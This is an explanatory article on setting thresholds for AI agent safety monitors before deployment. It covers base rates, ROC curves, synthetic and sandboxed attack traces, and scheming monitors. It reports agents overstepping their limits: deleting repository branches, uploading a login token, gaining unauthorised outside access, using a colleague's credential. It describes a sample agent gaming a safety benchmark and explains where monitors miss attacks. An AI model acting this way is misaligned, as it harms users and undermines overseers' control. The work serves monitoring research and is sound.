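# Calibrating safety monitors for AI agents before deployment data exist

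## What a monitor's threshold decides and what is unknown before launch

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a user's task. It works in steps: it runs a command, edits a file or sends a message, reads the result, and chooses the next step. The record of one run, called a trace, contains the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, the results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. A safety monitor is a second program, often also a language model, that reads some or all of the trace and scores how dangerous the agent's behaviour looks. If the score rises above a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm or stops the action.

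Developers have to choose the threshold before deploying the agent, when no logs of real use exist. They make do with attacks they stage themselves, model-written traces, and traffic from another setting.

The harms at issue are often mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent and draws on an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was pursuing the user's goal but did more than the user had authorised.

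### Blocking monitors, reviewing monitors and the cost of their errors

The monitor in that coding agent is a blocking monitor, which checks an action before it runs. If it blocks a harmless command, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and tries another approach, so a false alarm usually causes just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a human. False alarms are more disruptive in other blocking designs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor for the company's security tests that blocks the action, ends the whole task and alerts a person. Under either design, if the monitor misses a harmful command, the command runs.

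A reviewing monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies use such monitors on their own agents. The monitor flags suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers assess them and decide how to respond. A false alarm does not interrupt the agent, but it takes up a reviewer's time. If the monitor misses a harmful action, nobody learns of the harm. Even a correct alarm can come too late to prevent harm, so GovAI asks companies to publish the delay between an attack and its detection.

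False alarms also wear down the people who read them. Anthropic runs automated monitors over its models' training environments and found that staff had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long.

### Error rates and the curve that joins them

Two rates describe how a monitor behaves at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions or traces it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful ones it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate.

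Reducing a monitor's false positives can sharply increase its misses, as Anthropic's coding monitor shows. Its first stage is a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking. Alone, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager ones. Anthropic reduced the false positives by adding a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flags, not by changing a threshold. With both stages running, Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%.

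A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful cases a scoring monitor catches against the share of harmless cases it flags, at every threshold from the highest score to the lowest. Choosing a threshold means choosing one point on this curve, which runs from (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line between the two. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

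An error rate also needs a unit. Anthropic counts errors per action. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of an output whose score crosses the threshold, and it counts at most one false alarm per harmless sequence, however long the sequence is. The two rates aren't interchangeable, because they can be very different for the same monitor. If a monitor flags 0.4% of harmless actions, each harmless run contains 100 actions, and the errors are independent, about a third of harmless runs will contain at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster in particular runs, which would lower that share.

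### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A monitor's precision is the chance that a particular alarm is correct. Neither error rate gives the precision, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful.

Take an invented monitor that flags 1% of harmless actions and catches 90% of harmful ones. Over a million actions, ten of them harmful, it catches nine. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, nine finds cost more than 800 hours of reading. Now let harm be ten times as common and leave the monitor alone:

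| | 10 harmful in 1,000,000 | 100 harmful in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct alarms | 9 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.09% (1 alarm in 1,112) | 0.9% (1 alarm in 112) |

Precision rises tenfold while both error rates stay where they were. In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false positive rate f,

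precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. For half of the alarms in the left-hand column to be correct, the monitor could raise only nine false alarms in a million actions, a false positive rate of about 1 in 111,000. Catching the tenth harmful action would barely change the result.

The argument came into security monitoring from research on computer break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. Two records in every 100,000 then belong to an attack. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be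 correct. If it caught a more realistic 70%, 58% of its alarms would be correct. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, that share would fall to around 2% even with perfect detection. The longer journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), recommends judging the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to catch, rather than the number of harmless events that could have set off an alarm. By that standard, a false positive rate that looks excellent on a ROC curve can be far too high. Axelsson had to cut the horizontal axis of one diagram at a false positive rate of 0.01% to make the useful region visible.

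Estimates of how many false alarms a person would tolerate were guesswork at the time. Axelsson knew of no experiments in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. A later experiment, run for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives this guess some support. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which the agent repeatedly asked permission to run commands, and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one. The dangerous request was refused by 13.6% of testers. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. A permission request is not a monitor's alarm, the testers weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic published the result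 in support of replacing such requests with its monitor. Still, the task resembles reading alarms at low precision, since both involve a long run of harmless items with one that matters, and the testers' attention fell as the run went on.

A monitor's precision on a benchmark can be misleading because it depends on the share of harmful cases, which the benchmark's makers choose. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can foresee harm from the early steps of a trace. It pairs each harmful trace with a harmless one, so half of its cases are harmful, but it also reports precision recalculated for a base rate of 8%. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, missed only 14% of harmful traces, but at that base rate only 35% of its alarms would be correct. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 14%. With the same error rates, precision would be about 86% on the benchmark's even mix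 and 0.6% if one trace in a thousand were harmful.

The main test set in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) is even more lopsided. The harm there is an agent quietly failing at its task, and 596 of the 660 runs are failures, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 90%. Naagarajan and Streif report the AUROC, which the proportion of failures doesn't affect. They recommend that where failures are rare, a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

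### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In the older sense of the word, a monitor is calibrated if its scores match probabilities, so that 80% of the actions it scores at 0.8 turn out to be harmful. Such scores would make the threshold simple to calculate from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the monitor should flag any action with a probability of harm above 1 in 1,001.

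Language models don't readily supply such scores. *PreAct-Bench* estimated each model's probability of harm by asking it to judge the same partial trace many times and counting how often it answered "malicious". Most models were close to certain one way or the other, while human raters spread their judgments almost evenly over the scale. Because the comparison is with human opinion rather than with how often harm followed, it measures disagreement with people more directly than error. Scores bunched at the two ends also leave few usable thresholds.

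In the other sense, used by Schirmer and colleagues, a developer calibrates the threshold. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate, such as flagging 5% of harmless traces, and uses a calibration set of labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the monitor within that rate. The scores need not be probabilities. If the developer halves every score and the threshold, the monitor flags the same traces.

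A change of setting affects the two kinds of calibration differently. Suppose a monitor's scores match probabilities perfectly on a test set where half of the cases are harmful, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of harm. If the monitor is moved to a setting where one action in 100,000 is harmful, but harmful and harmless actions look the same as before, a score of 0.9 means a probability of about 1 in 11,000. The scores are no longer calibrated, but a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless cases on the test set still flags 5% of them. The threshold loses its calibration when harmless actions start to look different. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume a calibration set drawn from the same distribution as deployment traffic, which nobody has before launch.

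### What a developer does not know before launch

Axelsson wrote that a well-founded threshold would need the distributions of the measured features both when a system runs undisturbed and when it is under attack, as well as soundly based rather than subjective probabilities of attack. A developer has none of this before an agent launches, and so does not know what harmless use or harmful behaviour will look like, or how common the harm will be. Each kind of stand-in data helps with only some of these unknowns.

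**Harmless use** determines the false positive rate, and the best guide to such use is proxy data, meaning real traffic from another setting. Anthropic measured its 0.4% false positive rate on 10,000 tool calls made by its own employees' agents. The work was real, but employees of an AI company may not use a coding agent as its customers do. Synthetic traces of ordinary tasks can cover uses for which no traffic exists yet, but they carry the habits of the model that wrote them. Naagarajan and Streif saw this effect in customer-service tasks where one model played the customer and another was the agent. They tested a detector that measures how far a run's text lies from the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer but 0.547, barely above chance, with a local open model in that role. A developer who had tested it only with GPT-4o would have missed this drop.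 Under the same swap, the AUROC of a detector that read the agent's internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

Measuring the miss rate requires examples of **harmful behaviour**, and developers rely mostly on simulated attacks because real cases are scarce. Anthropic's coding monitor had a 17% miss rate on 52 real actions, or about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Developers can simulate as many attacks as they want, but the resulting miss rate applies only to the attacks they thought to write. When the testing firm Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in real coding traces, the same monitor missed 7% of them after improvements. Anthropic warned against reading that figure as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. More generally, GovAI notes that such estimates are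 informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Before launch, developers have little to check that resemblance against. In 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The company had not anticipated them in its pre-release testing, which had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Past incidents like these are good evidence about harmful behaviour, but only about the kinds that have already occurred.

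**The base rate** is the hardest of the three to estimate from proxy data. A set of simulated attacks contains no information about it, because the developer decides how many attacks to include. Rates taken from other sources may measure something different. The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* is the share of malicious requests among users' queries to chatbots, which the paper describes as only the nearest available proxy for how often a model misbehaves. Proxy traffic can at least give an upper bound. If careful review of 10,000 proxy actions finds no harm, the true rate in that setting is probably below 3 in 10,000. That bound is still thirty times the rate in the left-hand column of the table above, and the sample gives no lower bound.

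Much larger samples raise another difficulty because someone has to find the harm before counting it. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal sources. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million, and nothing else as severe. This rate covers only harm of that severity in those internal transcripts, and only what the search could detect. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

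A developer with good proxy traffic can forecast how many alarms reviewers will face, or how often a blocking monitor will interrupt its users, without knowing how common harm is. In the worked example, the monitor raises 10,009 alarms at the lower base rate and 10,089 at the higher one, because nearly all of them come from harmless actions. For the same reason, the alarm count is nearly useless as a measure of harm after launch. A tenfold rise in harmful actions adds less than 1% to the total, and reviewers will notice it only if they read the alarms closely enough to tell the correct ones from the false ones.

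## Making simulated attacks to test a monitor

Researchers usually use other language models to help produce harmful traces. The four main methods differ in how much of the trace a model makes up.

### Four ways to obtain a harmful trace

The method that takes the fewest resources is to have one model write the whole trace in a single response, including the user's request, the agent's commands and their output, without running any of the commands. The developer can ask for any setting and any kind of harm, but the model has to invent every file listing and error message and keep them consistent.

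Two models can also generate a simulated attack together. One plays the agent and receives a hidden harmful goal. The other plays the computer and makes up the output of each command the agent issues. The agent then has to react to output it did not write, as a real agent does.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent's commands really run but any damage has no outside consequences. The developer gives the agent an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, called a side task, then deletes the secret instruction from the trace before the monitor reads it. A program can then inspect the sandbox to check whether the harm occurred.

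A developer who already has harmless traces can insert a harmful step into them. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with runs by five models on a public tool-use benchmark and kept only those that executed without a mistake. For each step, they checked which of 12 kinds of fault could plausibly occur there, such as passing a secret key to a weather tool. They then edited in a fault and cut the trace off at that point. A model supplied details such as the fake key, but fixed code changed the trace, so the label identifies the exact step. Nobody reran the edited traces, so the label records a planted hazard, which is weaker evidence than observed harm. Apollo Research used the same method to plant attacks in real coding work for the Claude Code monitor.

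| Method | Realism | Variety | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes the whole trace | The model invents every tool output | Any setting a model can describe | Depend on the prompt and on a later check | A few model calls per trace |
| One model plays the agent, another its environment | The agent reacts to events, but the events are invented | Almost as wide | Depend on the prompt and on a later check | Several model calls per turn |
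| An agent pursues a side task in a sandbox | Commands and outputs are real, but the motive is assigned | Only the environments someone has built | A program checks whether the harm happened | High, and many runs fail |
| A harmful step goes into an existing trace | Real up to the edit, if the trace came from real use | Only edits that fit the traces at hand | The exact step is known, but the harm never ran | Low once the traces exist |

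A monitor may do well on edited traces because it is good at reading tool calls rather than at recognizing danger. Across the 20 models that Chen and colleagues tested as monitors, performance correlated strongly (0.79) with scores on benchmarks for handling structured data. It had almost no relation to how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it break its rules. Several of the 12 faults concern format, such as a missing data type in a tool's description.

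### How realistic simulated traces are

Researchers often measure realism by showing a language model a simulated transcript and a real one and asking which is more realistic. A perfect simulation would win half of these comparisons. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to Petri, an auditing tool in which one model improvises the user messages and tool outputs that another model receives. The simulated transcripts won between 1% and 14% of comparisons, depending on which model was both under test and acting as judge.

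Spending more computation on each simulated step raised the win rate to between 6% and 26%. The simulator drafted four versions of each step, revised each version twice using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and kept the one that looked most like real use. However, the simulator also departed further from the intended scenario. This is a serious drawback for testing monitors, because a trace labeled as an attack may no longer contain one.

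Low realism distorts a test most when the harmful traces are simulated and the harmless ones are real. Any sign of simulation then predicts the label, so a monitor can score well by detecting simulation rather than harm. Intrusion-detection researchers had a similar problem with artefacts in simulated network traffic. A developer can remove the clue by generating both kinds of trace in the same way, but then the harmless traces are unrealistic too, which makes the false positive rate measured on them less trustworthy.

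Simulated sessions are more realistic when they start from a real one. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had a simulator continue each one for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a tempting situation. In one such situation, the agent's own credential fails while a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. When a judge compared sessions with other real sessions for realism, the continued sessions won 42% of the time, the unaltered originals 43%, and scenarios built from scratch 29%. Much of each continued session is real text, so the judge has less simulated text to detect, and they found that 92% of the variation in win rates came from the choice of session.

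In this method, nobody tells the agent to misbehave, so any harm that results is closer to what an agent might do in real use. But the method can produce few examples. The three models that Lim and Neo tested used the colleague's credential in only 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions, so collecting 100 examples would take about 1,700 to 10,000 runs. Other situations produced the unwanted behaviour far more often.

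Simulated users may be easier to make realistic than simulated attacks. *PersonaForge* (2026) describes a system that imitates people talking to agents. In a blind study, annotators told real from simulated users with 51.6% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The study had only 16 transcripts in each of its four groups, too few to rule out a modest difference.

### From a written definition to 2,000 traces

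In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors using only synthetic traces, then tested them in sandboxes. They began with a written definition of the behaviour they wanted to catch, which they call a constitution. It defines scheming as an AI model "actively deceiving humans about its actions and intentions while pursuing misaligned ...". Behaviour must involve both deception and misaligned goals to count, and they left out cases on which reasonable people might disagree. The overeager actions in Anthropic's incident log would mostly fall outside this definition, because those agents were pursuing the user's goal. A monitor's miss rate for scheming is therefore a poor guide to how often it would miss overeagerness.

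Storf and colleagues turned the definition into traces with two pipelines. In the first, STRIDE, a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the whole trace from a short specification that combines a setting, a user's task and, for harmful traces, a misaligned goal. They defined 77 settings, 376 tasks and 73 goals. Most of the settings resemble current uses of AI, but some involve brain implants or self-replicating space probes. In one example, a user asks the agent to run a safety benchmark on two AI models. The agent finds 58 repeated questions and keeps the easier version of each, which makes the models look safer than they are.

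Claude Sonnet 4 then checks the trace for realism. The prompt is written as if by a researcher who has mixed up real and generated transcripts and can't remember which kind this one is, so that either seems possible. Claude lists the evidence that the trace is real and the evidence that it is generated. A trace needs a realism score of at least 7 out of 10 to pass. If it scores lower, Gemini receives the criticism and rewrites the trace. Most traces pass after three or four rounds, and the pipeline stops after 15.

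In an early version of this loop, Claude kept naming the harmful behaviour as the unrealistic part, so Gemini's rewrites removed the attacks. Storf and colleagues fixed this by telling both models to ignore the misaligned actions when judging or improving realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran into much the same problem, because serious misbehaviour is rare and a model asked for a more typical transcript tends to drop it.

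The other pipeline, Gloom, uses one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and another as its environment. A model expands the definition, invents scenarios, and then writes several behaviours for each scenario. Some behaviours are attacks, and others tell the agent to act honestly but sometimes be clumsy or make accidental mistakes, so that the harmless traces include some that a poor monitor would flag. The agent acts out one behaviour over at most about 15 to 20 turns, while the environment model returns plausible tool outputs without helping or hindering it.

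Each pipeline supplied 1,000 traces, half of them harmful. In a preliminary study, adding more traces had barely changed which monitors performed best. The median STRIDE trace has 12 turns and about 4,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the scheming usually occurs in a few tool calls. The median Gloom trace has 10 turns but about 21,800 tokens, and the scheming is more often spread over several steps.

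### A filter that knows the intended attack

A model asked to produce a harmful trace doesn't always include the harm. If a trace is labeled "harmful" but contains no attack, a monitor that correctly ignores it is scored as having missed one. The data therefore needs filtering, and the obvious tool is another language model that reads each trace and looks for harm.

A filter that removes failed attempts from a set of simulated attacks does the same job as the monitor and probably makes the same mistakes. Suppose a pipeline produces 100 genuine attacks and the monitor would catch 80 of them. If the filter misses the same 20 attacks, it discards them as failed attempts. The monitor then catches every remaining attack, so its measured miss rate is 0% instead of 20%.

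Storf and colleagues therefore gave their filters privileged information, which the monitor does not receive. Each filter receives the attack the agent was supposed to carry out and, in STRIDE, a list of the messages that contain it. The filter only has to confirm that a known attack is present, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. Gloom's filter also has instructions not to reject an attack for being well hidden.

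This probably reduces the bias without removing it. Gloom's filter is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Storf and colleagues also used as a monitor. It would still discard attacks too intricate for it to confirm, even when given the answer. STRIDE keeps only traces with perfect scores on every check, which favours attacks that are easy to verify.

### The test on sandbox traces

For the test, Storf and colleagues used ControlArena, open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, to collect 7,500 traces, 1,500 from each of five environments. The agents did office work, used a command line, configured cloud servers or edited code that runs and evaluates AI models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a third of the traces. Half of the traces contain a completed side task, such as creating a hidden administrator account. The monitors received the user's messages, the tool calls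 and the outputs, but not the agent's written reasoning. They gave each trace a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

The measure of success was partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is 20% or less. At higher rates, false alarms would overwhelm any reviewer. If c(f) is the share of harmful traces that a monitor catches at a false positive rate of f, then

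partial AUROC = (1 / 0.2) × ∫ c(f) df, with f running from 0 to 0.2.

This score is the average share of attacks caught as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.1 because it catches attacks at the same rate as it flags harmless traces, which averages 10% over this range.

Storf and colleagues first compared 45 monitors, made by pairing 15 prompts with three language models. The monitor that did best on the synthetic Gloom traces scored 0.853 in the sandboxes, and the one that did best on the synthetic STRIDE traces scored 0.866. Performance on synthetic traces was a fair but imperfect guide to performance on sandbox traces. When they held the language model fixed and ranked the prompts on STRIDE traces, the best prompt beat the median prompt in the sandboxes. When they ranked the prompts on Gloom traces, the best prompt scored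 slightly lower than the median one, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Heavier tuning mostly did not help. Storf and colleagues rewrote prompts by hand after studying the errors and also ran two programs that rewrite prompts automatically. When they started from a prompt that had already won the simple comparison, sandbox scores generally stayed level or fell. Only hand refinement on STRIDE gave a statistically significant gain. Correcting one kind of error tended to create another, because a new instruction changes how the monitor scores every trace, and later revisions increasingly fitted quirks of the synthetic data. Refinement helped more when it started from a one-line prompt. One monitor made that way scored 0.895, the highest on the full test set, although nobody could have known beforehand that it would win.

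A pilot study with Kimi K2.6, an open model, found a similar result using a different method. Choosing a good prompt raised the model's partial AUROC by 0.19, and retraining it on all 2,000 synthetic traces gave no significant further improvement.

The pilot's results also varied widely by environment. With the best of the 15 prompts, Kimi scored 0.99 on command-line tasks but only 0.75 where agents edited the code that runs or evaluates models. It scored 0.78 on SHADE-Arena, a set of digital-assistant tasks, even though the pilot had dropped the 45% of those traces that were too long for its setup. A developer whose agent works on evaluation code would learn more from the 0.75 than from the average over all five environments.

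### Why tuning on sandbox data did not help

The monitors may have fallen short of a perfect score because they were tuned on synthetic traces. To test this, Storf and colleagues tuned a monitor on 1,000 separate sandbox traces from ControlArena, choosing the best prompt and model and then refining the prompt once by hand. It scored 0.81 on the test set (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than the monitors tuned on synthetic data, so the difference between synthetic and sandbox traces is probably not the only thing limiting their scores.

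Missing evidence could be part of the explanation. In a separate comparison, monitors that could read the agent's reasoning caught some attacks that had left no sign in the tool calls. More realistic training data wouldn't help a monitor that sees only actions catch those attacks. There may also be a limit to what prompting can achieve, though the Kimi pilot showed no sign that modest retraining raises it.

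The 0.81 is weak evidence, however. Data from the test's own environments should work at least as well as synthetic data, so a lower score suggests a problem with the tuning. The tuning was brief, and the 1,000 traces covered only some of the five environments. Longer tuning on traces from all five might have produced a higher score. The experiment also compares two kinds of simulation. Someone requested the scheming in both the synthetic traces and the sandboxes, so neither shows how well a monitor would detect an agent that schemes without being asked.

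The sandbox labels are reliable because a program confirmed every successful attack. In about 49% of the runs with a side task, the agent did not complete it. Storf and colleagues excluded these runs because they couldn't distinguish an agent that had tried and failed from one that had ignored the instruction. At that rate, collecting 3,750 harmful traces takes about 7,350 runs. The exclusion also removes failed attempts, which a deployed monitor will encounter and its operators would want to know about. Failed attempts might be easier to catch if they are clumsy, or harder if the agent gave up early. The test can't show which, because it includes only completed attacks and runs in which the agent had no harmful instruction.

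### Labels for individual steps

A blocking monitor has to decide at a particular step, so its test data need a label for each step as well as for the whole trace. *PROACT-AGENT* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found contradictory step labels in some of the existing datasets it combined. These labels marked a trace as unsafe at one step and safe again later, a pattern the paper calls safety drift.

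How to label an action that follows an unsafe one depends on what the label means. If an agent sends a password to a stranger and then lists the files in a folder, the second action is harmless in itself, but a monitor that can end the run should have stopped the agent before it got there. Jia and colleagues labelled each point in a trace by whether the agent should be allowed to continue. They took the majority label from four language models, used a fifth to resolve disagreements, and discarded everything after the first unsafe point. This produced 155,780 labelled partial traces, half in English and half in Chinese. Discarding the later actions suits a monitor that ends the run, but it suits Claude Code's monitor less well, because that monitor blocks a single action and lets the agent carry on, so it must also judge what the agent does next.

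Jia and colleagues trained a small language model on these labels as a monitor. On traces from two datasets kept out of training, it flagged the first unsafe point and nothing before it in 90.6% of the unsafe traces. But language models decided where those points were, and humans did not systematically check them, so the figure measures the monitor's agreement with those models. The trial on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, provides stronger evidence because the benchmark's own checks determine whether an attack succeeded. The monitor cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 0.4% over 10,439 cases. It also stopped 7 of 97 harmless runs, which implies a false positive rate between about 4% and 14%.

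Other datasets avoid doubtful labels by controlling what goes into each trace. *Trust No Tool* (2026) builds matched pairs in which a tool behaves harmlessly in one version and turns harmful at the final step in the other. Agreement on whether the labels were correct was 92.5%, and the dataset excludes cases where disagreement persisted. Storf and colleagues had also left out ambiguous behaviour. Leaving out doubtful cases makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real traffic, which includes them. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) keeps one hard kind of harmless trace, in which a danger arises and the agent handles it safely. A monitor that reacts to any sign of danger will raise false alarms on these traces.

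### Why a good ranking does not give a threshold

Partial AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful traces above harmless ones. Like full AUROC, it doesn't depend on the share of harmful traces, so the even split in the data from Storf and colleagues doesn't distort it. Precision does depend on that share, so it would look far better on those data than in deployment, as it does on *PreAct-Bench*.

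The 20% limit is also much higher than most developers could tolerate. False positive rates below 1% make up only a twentieth of the range, so a monitor that caught no attacks at those rates could still have a partial AUROC of 0.95. A team that can flag only one harmless trace in a hundred therefore can't rely on a score of 0.866.

Coarse scores further limit the choice of threshold. A whole-number scale from 1 to 10 has only nine thresholds that flag some scores and not others. If 3% of harmless traces receive a 10, no threshold can bring the false positive rate below 3% unless it flags nothing. Storf and colleagues still found the ten-point scale far better than a yes-or-no answer, with a partial AUROC of 0.905 against 0.269 in one comparison using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Retraining can destroy that advantage. After retraining at the highest learning rate in the pilot, Kimi gave about 87% of validation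 traces either a 1 or a 10.

Even with finer scores, a threshold set on synthetic traces can fail in deployment while the monitor still ranks traces correctly. For example, if harmless synthetic traces score 2 and attacks score 6, a threshold of 4 separates them. If the messier work of real users adds 3 points to both, every attack still scores above every harmless trace, but the threshold flags everything.

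Jia and colleagues measured how much error rates can change in practice. Their monitor gives a verdict without a score, so its threshold is effectively fixed. In one experiment, they trained it on part of two datasets. On the rest of those datasets, its false positive rate was 0.9% and its miss rate was 2.8%. On two other datasets, labeled by the same committee, the rates were 4.1% and 12.7%. A developer who relied on the first result would have had more than four times as many false alarms as planned.

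## Setting the threshold from stand-in data

A developer has to decide what a threshold should achieve before computing it. It could minimize the total harm from errors, cap false alarms, cap misses, or keep the number of alarms within what reviewers can handle. The developer needs different data for each of these targets.

### Costs, ceilings and budgets

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and an action is harmful with probability p. Flagging the action costs (1 − p)C_FP on average, and letting it through costs pC_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

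p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This formula gave the earlier figure of 1 in 1,001 for a miss that is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It works only if the monitor's scores match probabilities. With other scores, the developer can try every threshold t on labelled data and keep the one that gives the lowest value of

b × C_FN × m(t) + (1 − b) × C_FP × f(t),

where b is the base rate, m(t) the miss rate and f(t) the false positive rate.

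The best threshold depends strongly on the base rate of harmful actions. Suppose again that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the detection rate rises by at least 1 percentage point for each 0.1-point rise in the false positive rate. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the detection rate has to rise by at least 10 points for the same increase in false positives.

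In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a version of the cost rule to set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The team chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless data, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. They chose the thresholds using only short prompts, while the test data also included long documents, longer conversations and new attacks. They deliberately kept the two datasets separate so that the thresholds would not be fitted to the test data.

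The tenfold difference between these weights applies to error rates, not numbers of errors. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, weights of 50 on the false alarm rate and 5 on the miss rate would make one miss count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one in 100 were an attack, a miss would count as much as only about ten. A developer who copies the weights to another setting may therefore change the relative importance of misses and false alarms without noticing.

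A ceiling on false alarms does not require a base rate. The developer picks the lowest threshold that stays within the ceiling, since lower thresholds catch more harm. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, applied several ceilings at once to a system that guards a chatbot against requests about chemical weapons. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the chatbot's answer. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits:

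- at most 0.5% additional false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations;
- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5% additional false positives on OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals.

Having several limits prevents a low false-alarm rate on ordinary chat from hiding constant false alarms on harmless questions that sound dangerous. An earlier prototype from the same project used thresholds that favoured robustness over avoiding false alarms, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

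A review budget usually limits how many false alarms a monitor can raise. If a team can read 50 alarms a day and the agent completes 20,000 runs a day, the monitor can flag 0.25% of runs. The threshold is then the score that 0.25% of proxy traces exceed. This calculation depends on the traffic forecast but barely on the unknown base rate. If the agent completes twice as many runs as expected, the team gets about 100 alarms a day.

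A reviewing monitor doesn't need a fixed threshold, because it can send reviewers the 50 highest-scoring runs each day. A blocking monitor can't do this, because it has to decide on each action before it has seen the rest of the day's actions.

Choosing a threshold that limits misses requires labelled harmful examples. A developer may also want to limit both false positives and misses, for example to at most 0.1% and 5% respectively. If no point on the monitor's ROC curve meets both limits, the developer has to improve the monitor or relax a limit.

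### Taking a quantile of harmless scores

The simplest way to meet a false-alarm ceiling is to run the monitor on harmless proxy traces and sort them by score. With 10,000 traces and a ceiling of 0.1%, the monitor can flag at most ten, so the developer sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score and flags anything above it. If the monitor scores every step and raises an alarm the first time a score exceeds the threshold, the developer sorts the traces by their highest step score.

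Ten false alarms in 10,000 traces give an estimated false positive rate of 0.1%, but because ten is a small count, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Even if the proxy traffic represents real use perfectly, reviewers could face half as many false alarms as planned, or nearly twice as many.

Seeing no alarms at all doesn't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of n independent traces passing without an alarm would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 traces. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 traces without an alarm to support the claim that the rate is below 0.1%. Each alarm raises the requirement:

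| False alarms seen | Harmless traces needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

In the last row, the observed rate is only 0.06%. To be confident that the true rate is below a ceiling, a developer has to aim for an observed rate well below it.

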